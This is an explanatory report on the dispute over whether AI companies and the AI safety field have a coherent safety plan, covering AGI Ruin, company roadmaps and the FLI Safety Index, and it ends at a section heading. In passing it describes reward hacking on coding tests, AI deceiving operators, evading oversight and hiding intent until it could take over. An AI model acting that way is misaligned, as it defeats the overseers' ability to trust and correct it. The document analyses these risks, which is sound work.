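# Does AI safety need a plan? The complaint that nobody has one, and the case for distributed effort

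## What counts as a plan for AI safety

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet but which several companies are openly trying to build. Researchers and commentators have long complained that neither these companies nor the people who study the danger have a coherent plan for building such systems safely. Others in the field reply that the technology is too uncertain for anyone to write such a plan, or that a single plan would do harm. They would rather look a few years ahead, prepare for what they foresee, and let many groups try different approaches. The dispute is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because participants use the word "plan" to mean at least four different things.

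### The danger a plan would address

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The interval between the two may be short. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from the pessimistic side of the field, argues that once AI has the general ability that lets people do science, it will probably surpass human intelligence immediately or very soon afterwards. Forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive vary widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that it is probably only a few years away.

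Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing out its goals, so the system can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. For example, a coding assistant may find the tests its users are going to run and write a program that passes them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and current systems already do it. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that such examples do not much resemble the thing to fear, a competent system with an ambitious goal of its own. He thinks a catastrophe from misalignment is plausible but will probably not happen.

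When a company finds a fault in ordinary software, it withdraws the product and ships a repair. The worry about very capable AI is that a failure could leave people unable to repair anything. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, compared existing definitions of "loss of control" and found that some emphasise situations with no clear path to regaining control, while others include failures that current systems already show. The International AI Safety Report 2026 focuses on the more serious situations. Its scenarios involve systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

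Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built the best-known version of the argument around what he calls the first critical try. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he describes it as the first time developers run an AI at a level of intelligence where an unaligned system would kill everybody. He grants that developers can learn a good deal beforehand from weaker systems, but they cannot learn from that failure because nobody would survive it. Weaker systems may also be poor guides to stronger ones, since some problems, such as an AI deliberately deceiving its operators, may appear only once a system is capable enough to attempt them. Shah accepts part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that safety methods must carry over from AIs that cannot take over to AIs that can, and that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed. But he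 expects developers to see many of the underlying problems early enough to work on them.

### Four meanings of "plan"

A riverside city that expects a serious flood in some coming year could claim to have a flood plan if it had any one of four documents.

A city preparing for floods might have a roadmap, a list of the core problems with candidate solutions to try for each. Its engineers might list a weak embankment near the old bridge, which could need a higher wall or a relief channel; storm drains that run backwards at high water, which could need valves or bigger pumps; and hospital generators in the basement, which could move to the roof. AI safety has roadmaps of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026), sorts research under headings such as risk assessment and the development of trustworthy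 systems, then divides these into narrower items, such as assessing loss-of-control risk and finding ways to verify that a system works as specified. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a roadmap for a single company, and goes through risks and possible countermeasures in more than a hundred pages.

A contingency plan sets out what a group will do if particular events occur or if its chosen approach fails. In a city's flood plan, for example, police close the underpass and buses clear the two lowest streets when the gauge at the bridge reads four metres, and a neighbouring city sends pumps if the city's own stop working. AI companies tie their contingency plans to test results. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah described it to 80,000 Hours, sets its warning thresholds below the level of ability that the company would consider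 dangerous, so that there is still a safety margin when a model is just under a threshold. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* similarly proposes requiring developers across the industry to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each of a series of capability thresholds.

An end-state plan describes the safe situation a group is aiming at and the steps that lead to it. To write one, the city would describe the valley it wants in 2050, with the low quarter turned back into water meadow and its residents rehoused uphill, and then work out which streets the council should buy first. Kokotajlo's group wrote such a plan for AI, called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author helped write the plan, describes its year-by-year course to 2040, which depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate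 AI jointly.

A shared plan assigns work across many organisations. In a flood plan, for example, the city raises the wall, the water company replaces the pumps, the railway widens its culvert, and farmers upstream let their fields flood first. Cities want such plans because one district's wall can push water into the next. No comparable plan divides the work of AI safety among companies, universities and governments. In its essay, OpenAI makes a more basic complaint, that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Even common standards would not be a shared plan in this sense, because they apply the same rules to everyone without assigning the work.

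A group can have one kind of plan and lack another, and people in AI safety often talk past one another because they mean different kinds. On LessWrong, a forum where many of these arguments happen, commenters pressed Shah about a roadmap for superintelligence. Shah denies that it makes sense to "have a plan" in the sense usual there. At one point in the thread, "roadmap" meant a sketch of a future that goes well, with details to fill in later, and Shah said that in his experience large, complex projects do not generally have one. Later it meant a collection of core technical problems with plausible solutions to try. He answered that his company's paper contains a plan by that standard, but that the standard has almost nothing to do with what people in AI safety normally mean by "plan". In this report's terms, he rejected the demand for an end-state plan and claimed to have a roadmap, and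 the two answers are consistent.

### Whose plan is missing

The complaint that nobody has a plan is aimed at AI companies, the safety research community and governments. These groups differ in what they could plan, even if all of them were fully willing.

A company decides on its own training runs and releases, so it can meet a demand to publish a contingency plan. MIRI made roughly this demand when Rob Bensinger, writing up a point of Yudkowsky's, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to write down their alignment plans and announce them. The plans could branch where the companies expected to resolve some uncertainty later, and could leave sensitive details vague.

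Nobody is in charge of the research community. It consists of university groups, nonprofits, funders and the companies' own safety teams, and *AGI Ruin* directs much of its complaint at this field as a whole. Anyone can write a roadmap for it without asking permission, but a shared plan requires much more, because the others would have to agree to follow its author.

Governments can bind competing firms by law and each other by treaty. Astral Codex Ten complains mainly about governments and society at large. It finds only proposals to regulate a little more, regulate a little less or react as things come up, and no picture of what success would look like.

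An answer for one of these groups does little to address complaints about the others. A long technical paper from Google DeepMind doesn't answer a complaint about Washington, and Shah defended only his own company.

### Missing, inadequate or unenforced

People who say that nobody has a plan may mean that no plan exists, that the existing plans would fail, or that nobody is bound to carry them out. A city preparing for floods could have any of these problems. It might have no plan, a plan for a wall that is a metre too low, or a sound design whose budget the council spends on something else after two dry years.

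MIRI's challenge to the companies distinguishes having a plan from having a good one. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which Bensinger summarises as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but praised OpenAI for having a plan and stating it. They argued that a written plan makes a project state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and see what has to change when new information comes in. *AGI Ruin* makes this distinction less clearly, moving within a few sentences from saying that there is no plan to saying that every candidate plan has gaping holes.

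A published plan may not bind the company that wrote it. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company which makes a commitment in a blog post will be able to get out of it later if it wants to. His example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models. As he remembered it, the first version used the word "commit" often, and later versions softened many of those passages. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added afterwards that the third version mostly dropped the term. Shah approved of the softening because research keeps changing what the best action is. He would rather have outside auditors check what companies actually do.

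Competition could also make a technically sound plan fail. Critics often say that AI companies plan to automate alignment research, which means using AI systems to do the research that makes later AI systems safe. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that the companies now put most of their human researchers on making AI more capable. It argues that a leading company with a rival only a few months behind would have the same reason to put most of its automated researchers on that work too.

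A single document is enough to refute the claim that no plan exists, if both sides agree on what kind of plan they mean. It is much weaker evidence about whether the plan would work, and almost no evidence about whether the company would follow it under pressure.

### Adapting and working separately

Those who reject the demand for a plan tend to defend two alternatives, often together. One is the adaptive approach, which is to forecast risks some way ahead, prepare for them, and repeat as evidence arrives. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a LessWrong post with the transcript of his 80,000 Hours interview, Shah says that his team often looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the subject. If the team were unprepared for what was coming, the possible responses would include slowing down, pausing development or talking to governments. The city's engineers do much the same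 if they study the rainfall outlook each autumn and strengthen whichever stretch of wall the next few winters threaten most.

Distributed effort means that many groups choose their own work on AI safety without a common plan. It is like flood protection along a river where the railway, the water company and the householders each protect their own land as they think best.

The adaptive approach concerns how often a group revises its course, while distributed effort concerns how many groups are choosing one. One company can adapt alone. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can be used in research on more capable successors. Neither step required a common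 plan with Anthropic's rivals. Conversely, if a hundred groups each followed their own rigid plan for ten years, the field would be distributed but not adaptive.

A defence of adapting is not automatically a defence of separate efforts, because the two help under different conditions. Adapting helps if evidence of trouble arrives while somebody can still act on it, which the first critical try puts in doubt. Separate efforts can help even if no single group ever learns anything, as long as the groups make different mistakes.

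Both alternatives allow for written plans. A contingency plan suits a group that means to adapt, because it settles in advance how the group should respond to particular evidence. In the interview, Shah lists pausing as a possible response but doesn't say what finding would prompt it. He isn't opposed to written plans as such. Commenting on another author's plan, which had two layers of priority, he said that he broadly liked it but objected to what he saw as an unwarranted mentality of doom.

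### The dispute from 2022 to late 2026

Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. OpenAI then described its approach to alignment research in a blog post, and MIRI responded with its challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind. Google DeepMind published its long paper in April 2025. Wiblin interviewed Shah on 4 December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3. Shah mentions Gemini 3 in the LessWrong thread, which he began by objecting to the claim that every company's safety plan is to have AIs do its "alignment homework".

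The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, the same month the Singapore Consensus came out. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 19 November Zvi Mowshowitz headed one section of *AI #195*, part of his weekly survey of AI news, "There Is No Plan" and invited anyone whose company had a better one to tell him about it. By then the debate centred on "handoverism", the idea of deliberately letting AIs take charge. A week later, in *AI #196*, Mowshowitz noted that many critics were accusing Anthropic of planning this and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied at length.

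Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's essay on limits to superintelligence both came on 30 November. In early December, Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* argued that most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better solution. Every alternative he could name was at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

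## The charge that the AI safety field has no plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this charge near the end of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Earlier in the list, he argues that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. In items 38, 42 and 43, he explains why he doubts that the people working on the problem will manage it.

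### What surviving worlds have

In item 38, Yudkowsky writes that the field makes no real progress on its lethal problems because of how people choose their work. Researchers pick manageable problems because they can solve them, publish a paper and win funding, whereas if they picked a problem on which everyone's survival depends, they would probably fail and have nothing to show for it. He adds that people in the field cannot tell real progress from imitation, so another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

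Item 42 begins "There's no plan." Yudkowsky uses "surviving worlds" to mean possible histories in which people live through the arrival of AGI. He thinks a surviving world would have had a public, written plan for getting through several decades before this stage. In the actual world, he sees gaping holes in every candidate plan as soon as he looks at it, and he thinks most organisations don't even realise they need one.

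In item 43, he describes how people in surviving worlds behave. Key people look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that job to critics. If someone points out a problem that might become lethal later, others answer with a way to solve it or a reason it shouldn't arise, rather than dismissing it by saying that experiments will settle the matter.

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

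1. A serious mistake on the first critical try kills everyone, so people have to find such mistakes beforehand.
2. Worlds that succeed in this have a written, public plan for surviving, and the people responsible for it hunt for its flaws.
3. Our world has no plan that withstands a quick inspection, and few people hunt for flaws in their own.
4. Therefore our world is not on course to survive.

The claim that surviving worlds have a plan rests on reasoning, since nobody has observed other civilisations meeting superintelligence. The argument is that people have to reason their way through the first critical try in advance, and writing the reasoning down lets others check it. Yudkowsky treats a plan as necessary, but he expects many of the worlds that have one to die anyway.

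The argument needs an end-state plan. A roadmap is not enough, because it can leave out what happens when a careless rival builds the same technology six months later, a danger that Yudkowsky stresses early in his list. The argument does not require a shared plan. In a blog post of 15 September, MIRI (2025) imagined a single AI project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and still judged that by far the most likely outcome was that everyone dies. A pessimist may even prefer separate efforts. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, one such writer doubts that technical alignment research can succeed in time, but wants people to pursue several options in parallel because the future is hard to predict.

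Yudkowsky would settle for an imperfect plan, so his complaint can't be dismissed as a demand for something no field could supply. In his preamble, he says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also says that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, and he thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

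The claim that every plan fails on inspection is harder to defend, because Yudkowsky himself is the inspector. He argues in item 38 that the field cannot recognise progress, and if so, a researcher who finds a plan sound is just another person who cannot see its flaws. An outsider can settle the matter only by going through the plans one at a time. Yudkowsky concedes in item 41 that some of his analysis must be mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction, and claims that nobody else was able to write such a list. Some readers on LessWrong disputed that claim and pointed to earlier writing by other researchers that made many of the same points. Paul Christiano, a respected alignment researcher, published a long reply on 19 June 2022, two weeks after the list appeared.

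Item 42 is also out of date if taken literally, because people have since published several plans. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), for example, sets out what to do at different levels of support from governments and companies. Critics now have to base the charge on the holes in these plans.

### Too few people on the problem

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, made a more hopeful complaint in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (March 2023). He thought the problem was solvable but objected that hardly anyone was trying to solve it. He estimated, generously, that about 300 people did technical safety research full-time, compared with perhaps 100,000 working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members in a company of about 400.

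Aschenbrenner was less troubled by staff numbers than by the research itself. The usual methods relied on people to judge an AI's output, and he expected these methods to fail once the output became too complicated for people to judge. He gave the example of a future model that helps run a business and proposes a long series of actions and computer code. The owner wants to know whether the plan would break any laws, and nobody can tell. Aschenbrenner found little research that addressed this problem and had a route to solving it within five years. Much of the existing work was theory unconnected to real AI systems, or focused on techniques that he thought would predictably stop working.

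Aschenbrenner called the AI companies' approach the closest thing to a plausible plan that anyone had. They would push training on human judgements as far as it would go, then use AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones, and finally have AIs help with alignment research as the danger drew near. But he thought this was too much like "improvise as we go along and cross our fingers" to be the main plan. He wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to get COVID vaccines into use quickly.

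Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from the same lack of progress. Aschenbrenner argued that the effort put into alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence about whether the problem could be solved. In his view, more people and money could therefore change the outcome. Yudkowsky expects more money to produce noise rather than progress. He also doubts that distinguished scientists from other fields would do much better, since many of them made their names in fields where it is easy to tell good results from bad.

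On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, one commenter rejected the optimism. He argued that humans, companies, nations and animal species all have conflicting interests, so there may be no set of values to align an AI with. Worse, he said, believing that a solution exists encourages companies to keep building AI. Another commenter replied that this set the target too high, because a superintelligence aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be acceptable for humans. Aschenbrenner aimed lower still, for AI systems that reliably do what their operators tell them.

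His figures describe the field in early 2023, and he wanted a bigger effort with a credible roadmap more than he wanted a plan for the end state. OpenAI launched a team to work on the problem that July. It dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, according to a May 2024 CNBC headline cited in Wikipedia's article *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

### Work that nobody assigns

Some people who want a central plan accept that much of the present work is good, but fear that nobody is responsible for some of the necessary work. Similarly, when everyone along a river protects their own land, a flood can still come in through an old tunnel that nobody owns.

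Advocates of a central plan ask of every project in AI safety whether its complete success would make AI safe. If researchers discovered how to keep control of a superintelligence even if it was misaligned, somebody would still have to make every developer use the method, including those who would have to retrain their systems at great expense. If the United States and China agreed to stop racing, somebody would still have to check that both complied, and deal with other states and smaller groups that never signed. The advocates think the field has neglected the work of putting safety methods into use and enforcing them. A technical researcher may assume that policy specialists will take over once a method works, while the policy specialists are busy with export controls on computer chips.

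A written plan would make such a gap visible, so funders could pay for work on it and newcomers could choose to do that work. Advocates think even a bad plan would do this, since its most obvious flaws would show where help is needed. They ask critics to offer a better plan instead of only criticizing the current one.

Item 38 suggests how such gaps arise. If researchers favour problems on which they can publish a success, they will tend to avoid slow, thankless work such as persuading a legislature or designing an inspection regime. There is some evidence that this happens. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Michael Dickens's review of the field, concentrates on policy advocacy because he found it particularly neglected, more so than policy research. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that most lawmakers and members of the public have not heard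 of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Alfour complains that policy organisations act as though the difficulty were persuading people, and so worry about seeming respectable, when the first task is to inform them.

Both writers favour advocacy, and Alfour devised a campaign for it, so neither is neutral. Their examples also weaken the case for a central plan. Dickens found a gap by reviewing the field on his own. ControlAI, Alfour's campaign group, saw a gap and began to fill it with its own programme, the Direct Institutional Plan. So people can find missing work, and sometimes do it, without a plan for the whole field. However, they might have done so years earlier with a central plan, and nobody can say how often groups working separately miss a gap altogether, because a gap that everybody misses goes unreported.

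The argument therefore supports something smaller than a shared plan. To notice that enforcement is missing, the field needs a list of everything that has to happen, including non-technical work, and a rough count of the people working on each item. One person could draw up this roadmap. Filling the gap takes someone with money or authority. A large funder, for example, could offer grants for work on enforcement without asking the rest of the field to agree.

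Agreement on a plan would be hard to get in any case. The physicist Max Tegmark divides the safety community into people who would race to superintelligence safely and people who would not race to it at all. The LessWrong post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls that division counterproductive. Whatever the right labels are, a plan that assigned people to help one company win a race would be no use to someone who wants to stop the race.

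Asking whether a finished project would make AI safe also assumes that the work can be finished. Casper (2025), in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, argues that safety depends more on sustained vigilance and adaptable rules than on one-time interventions or narrow technical fixes. If he is right, no plan will have a last step. But someone would still have to hire people for ongoing work such as inspections, so his objection does not resolve the worry about unassigned work.

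### Apollo and COVID

In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, an essay of 20 March, Dickens (2026) writes that solving a hard problem looks like the Apollo programme, with engineers working out minute details, running one simulation after another and preparing for remote possibilities, while failing to solve one looks like the world's response to COVID. He thinks the work on alignment does not resemble Apollo and that if it succeeds anyway, it will be by luck. He cannot see how the chance of extinction on the present course could be below 25 per cent.

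Much of his evidence concerns AI companies, but some is about the field as a whole. AI capabilities receive more than a hundred times as much investment as safety. Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, yet in his view they act as if they were certain it isn't hard, and do little to resolve the disagreement with pessimists. They also make elementary mistakes in reasoning. One is to assume that a model isn't deceiving anyone because it shows no deception in its chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. That text doesn't reveal what happens in the network's inner layers. Another is to conclude that a system cannot go wrong because nobody has thought of a way it could.

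Dickens is just as impatient with people who argue that solving alignment at the first attempt would be too hard, so researchers will have to use trial and error. They then assume that trial and error must be available. He answers with a scene from the film *Apollo 13* in which an engineer protests that nobody can run the spacecraft on twelve amps. If twelve amps is all they have, the protest doesn't change that, and the astronauts will die unless someone finds a way to manage.

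A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, who posts as Denkenberger, objected that a person's estimate of "doom" may not be an estimate of extinction. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans die as a result at 11 per cent, and Denkenberger added that he thought extinction much less likely. So some of the people whose low numbers puzzle Dickens may be answering a different question. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, asked what period the 25 per cent covered. Dickens replied that he had no exact period in mind but was assuming superintelligence would come fairly soon. He could see a good argument for a lower figure if it were thirty years away. Pressed further, he guessed an 80 per cent chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

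He also admitted in the comments that he had made many strong claims and spent very little time justifying them. In particular, he describes the mistakes he sees in researchers' reasoning only in general terms and names no papers that contain them, so a reader cannot tell how common they are.

COVID supports Dickens's argument less well than Dickens suggests. Aschenbrenner used the same episode to argue for hope. In February 2020 he despaired because nobody seemed to care, but within a couple of weeks Americans went from dismissing the virus to locking down. His model for a serious alignment effort, Operation Warp Speed, also came from the pandemic. Anyone who had judged the chances of a vaccine by how things looked that February would have been much too pessimistic. But governments reacted to COVID after people had begun to die of it, which would be too late on a first critical try with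 AI.

### Judging the effort from outside

Yudkowsky and Dickens both predict how the field will fare from how it looks now. The strength of that inference depends on how often a successful effort would look the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person believes 90 of every 100 worlds like ours survive, and that nine of the ten doomed worlds have a safety effort as disorderly as ours. If 27 of the surviving worlds are equally disorderly, then nine of the 36 disorderly worlds are doomed. On learning that our world is disorderly, the person should raise their estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 25, which is Dickens's minimum. If 72 of the surviving worlds are disorderly, then nine of 81 are doomed, and the estimate rises only to 11 per cent. Yudkowsky in effect says that hardly any surviving world is disorderly, which would put the risk close to 100 per cent.

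Which number is nearer the truth depends mainly on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, careless people will often succeed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described such a world in his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*. In his story, it is easy to make AI systems of roughly human ability do what their operators intend. Such systems then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, which puts people in a good position to stop anyone from deploying something dangerous. People would still have to stop the misaligned systems that do exist and keep AI aligned as it goes beyond human level. Karnofsky grants that alignment may instead prove extremely hard. His subtitle refers to avoiding catastrophe "by luck", so he and Dickens agree on how much success would depend on luck but disagree about how likely that luck is.

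This may explain the optimism that baffles Dickens. Someone can accept every item on his list and still put the risk at 10 per cent because they think the problem is fairly easy. If they already took the field's disorder into account, reading about it gives them no reason to raise their estimate.

Some of what critics complain about would probably appear in a well-run effort too. Researchers who don't know which approach will work ought to disagree and try several. Early plans for a new technology have holes, and publishing the plans lets everyone see them. If fifty groups were pursuing thirty theories of alignment, we could infer little from that alone about the competence of any of them.

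Other signs are more informative, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists some of them in *What makes a good AI safety plan*. A good plan covers what happens if a key assumption proves wrong, and how anyone would know early on whether the plan was working. It is also specific enough for other people to judge whether and how they could contribute. Dickens gives an example from cryptography, where the designers of a new algorithm normally let experts attack it for two to five years before anyone relies on it. A careless group would find this hard to fake, because the attackers work for somebody else and want to break the algorithm.

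The field does worse on these signs than on general tidiness. Some organisations test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, but no company waits years for outsiders to attack a safety method before depending on it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training later in 2026, after Dickens wrote. Anyone who had counted the absence of such delays as a sign of carelessness should now count them, at least a little, as a sign of care.

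Outsiders still see only what people choose to publish, so a company with careful private plans can look the same to them as a company with none. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky to insist that the plan be public.

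## The charge that AI companies have no plan, and the documents they point to

Since December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the AI Safety Index, a report card on the leading AI companies. For each edition, a panel of academics and nonprofit leaders grades the companies from A to F on six subjects. One is existential safety, which concerns how a company is preparing to control AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Anthropic has ranked first overall in every edition but has never scored above a D+ in existential safety.

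### How the companies scored

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence between May and November, most of it public, such as research papers, policy documents and news articles. They also sent each company an 85-question survey. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The reviewers graded each company against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals. The institute gave them a rough guide but let them weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and then averaged their grades.

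Later editions used much the same method and covered more companies. The existential-safety grades were:

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ | D− | D | F (three companies) |
| July 2025 | D | F | D− | F (four companies) |
| December 2025 | D | D | D | F (five companies) |
| July 2026 | D+ | D+ | D | F (six companies) |

The best-known line in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) is one reviewer's comment that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable. The institute printed the remark among its key findings, but it was the opinion of one of six panelists. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other five would have put it so strongly.

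The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) reported that the companies were racing towards superintelligence without presenting "any explicit plans" for controlling or aligning it. In the press release for the same edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) wrote that none of them had a robust strategy. This is a weaker claim, since a company could have an explicit plan that is not robust. Google DeepMind had published its long paper in April 2025, seven months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so "any explicit plans" was too strong unless it meant end-state plans.

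David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who has sat on all four panels, has moved towards the more defensible version of the charge. In Hardin's press release *AI Safety Index Released* (2024), he said it was horrifying that the companies had "no strategy" for preventing the human extinction their own leaders thought possible. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), he complained instead about a lack of progress towards credible plans.

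The reviewers in that edition credited the companies with some constructive attempts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and OpenAI's call for governance institutions, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on methods for inspecting a model's reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. The summary says that no company exceeds C−, which is true but puzzling, because the highest grade in the accompanying table is D+.

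### What the grades can show

A company's grade in existential safety reflects more than its plan. In the winter 2025 edition, the grade was based on four indicators: the company's strategy, its internal monitoring and control measures, its technical safety research, and its support for safety research elsewhere. A company could therefore improve its grade by giving more money to university researchers without changing its strategy. News reports sometimes treat the grade as a judgment of strategy alone. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025), for example, explained Anthropic's D as meaning that the company had no adequate strategy to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

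Small changes in grade between editions mean little. The institute changed its indicators along the way, and only four reviewers served on every panel. With only a handful of reviewers, replacing two or three could move a company's average by as much as anything the company did. OpenAI went from D− to F to D to D+, and the rise after the F may not reflect a real recovery.

The grades also depend on how strict the reviewers' standards are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another permanent member of the panel, wants proof that a company can hold the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, a figure he takes from requirements for nuclear reactors. He says company leaders admit to risks as high as one in three. In 2024 he suggested that the current way of building AI might never support such guarantees. A reviewer who believes this has no reason to give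 a high grade to any company that builds AI that way, however carefully it plans.

The institute isn't neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers are well qualified and may still be right, and the institute publishes much of the evidence they use. But a panel of researchers who thought alignment was fairly easy would probably have given the same documents higher grades.

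The biggest limit is that the panel, like other outsiders, sees only what companies publish or choose to disclose. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. The summer 2025 survey focused on whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the use of AI inside the companies.

But companies have had ample opportunity to disclose more. In July 2025 the institute asked all of them to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the systems they hoped to build. Five months later it asked them either to present a credible plan or to say clearly that they did not intend to build such systems. A company with a good plan could have earned considerable goodwill by publishing even an outline. After a year in which no company satisfied the panel, it is reasonable to suspect that none has an excellent unpublished plan.

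The charge is closest to literally true for some of the companies that received an F. In 2026 the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and said that the leaders of Mistral, a French company, played down the risks rather than describing any strategy for control. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework and deferred to guidance from the Chinese government. The panel said that, as a strategy for highly advanced AI, this was "complete passivity". The institute had acknowledged a year earlier that it grades companies on self-governance, which is less of a norm in China, where the state already regulates advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models openly, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

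The 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June, so it leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's later pauses and OpenAI's work on safety cases from September. It was still the newest edition on the institute's website in mid-November.

### The case against company plans in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The Index reports that company plans are weak but contains little explanation of why they would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*.

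Musk's plan for xAI was to build an AI that seeks the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire. They add that even if xAI succeeded, the outcome would be no better, because an AI that cared about truth above everything would have little use for happy, healthy, free humans, who are not an efficient way to produce truths. The supplement also reports that when xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions, and complained that the problem was in the model itself.

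Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed making AI submissive to people. Yudkowsky and Soares found his main account of the idea too vague to criticise easily. They point out that in 2023 he said companies would not give agency to the kind of AI they were then building, because it was too hard to control, and would never connect it to the internet and let it act freely. Two years later, companies were promoting AI agents as their next big product.

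Both criticisms rest on the argument that training might give an AI drives that make it friendly towards users now but lead it to act quite differently once it can invent technology and create new options for itself. The argument compares these drives to human appetites, which led our ancestors to eat healthy meals on the savannah. Modern people have much the same appetites, but now have the technology to make Oreos, and many of them eat badly.

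If that is right, the Grok episode is less useful to Yudkowsky and Soares than it looks. They say that an AI's early behavior has little bearing on what it will pursue as a superintelligence, so a polite Grok would not have reassured them. The episode is still relevant because xAI failed at a much easier task, getting a chatbot to be frank without being vile, and so has given nobody a reason to trust it with controlling what a superintelligence pursues.

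Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies may have no better plan in private, though many readers will assume that large companies full of technical experts must have one. Their example is bank passwords. The person who wrote the American guidelines that encouraged short, gibberish passwords apologised in 2017, since long, memorable ones are harder for a machine to guess, but many banks still required gibberish in 2025. Those banks employ security experts, but passwords may not matter much to their profits, and a chief executive may be unable to tell which expert to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are incompetent at safety for the same ordinary reasons.

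The comparison fits some safety problems better than others. A chatbot that insults customers or leaks their emails costs its maker money, so AI companies have a commercial reason to make today's models behave. They have much less commercial reason to prepare for a model that behaves perfectly until it can take over, because it would give customers nothing to complain about before then.

The supplement covers Musk, LeCun, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google DeepMind's paper, which a defender of the companies would cite first. That omission is the weakest point in its complaint that companies have shown the world only vague aspirations and gimmicks.

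### What the companies' documents contain

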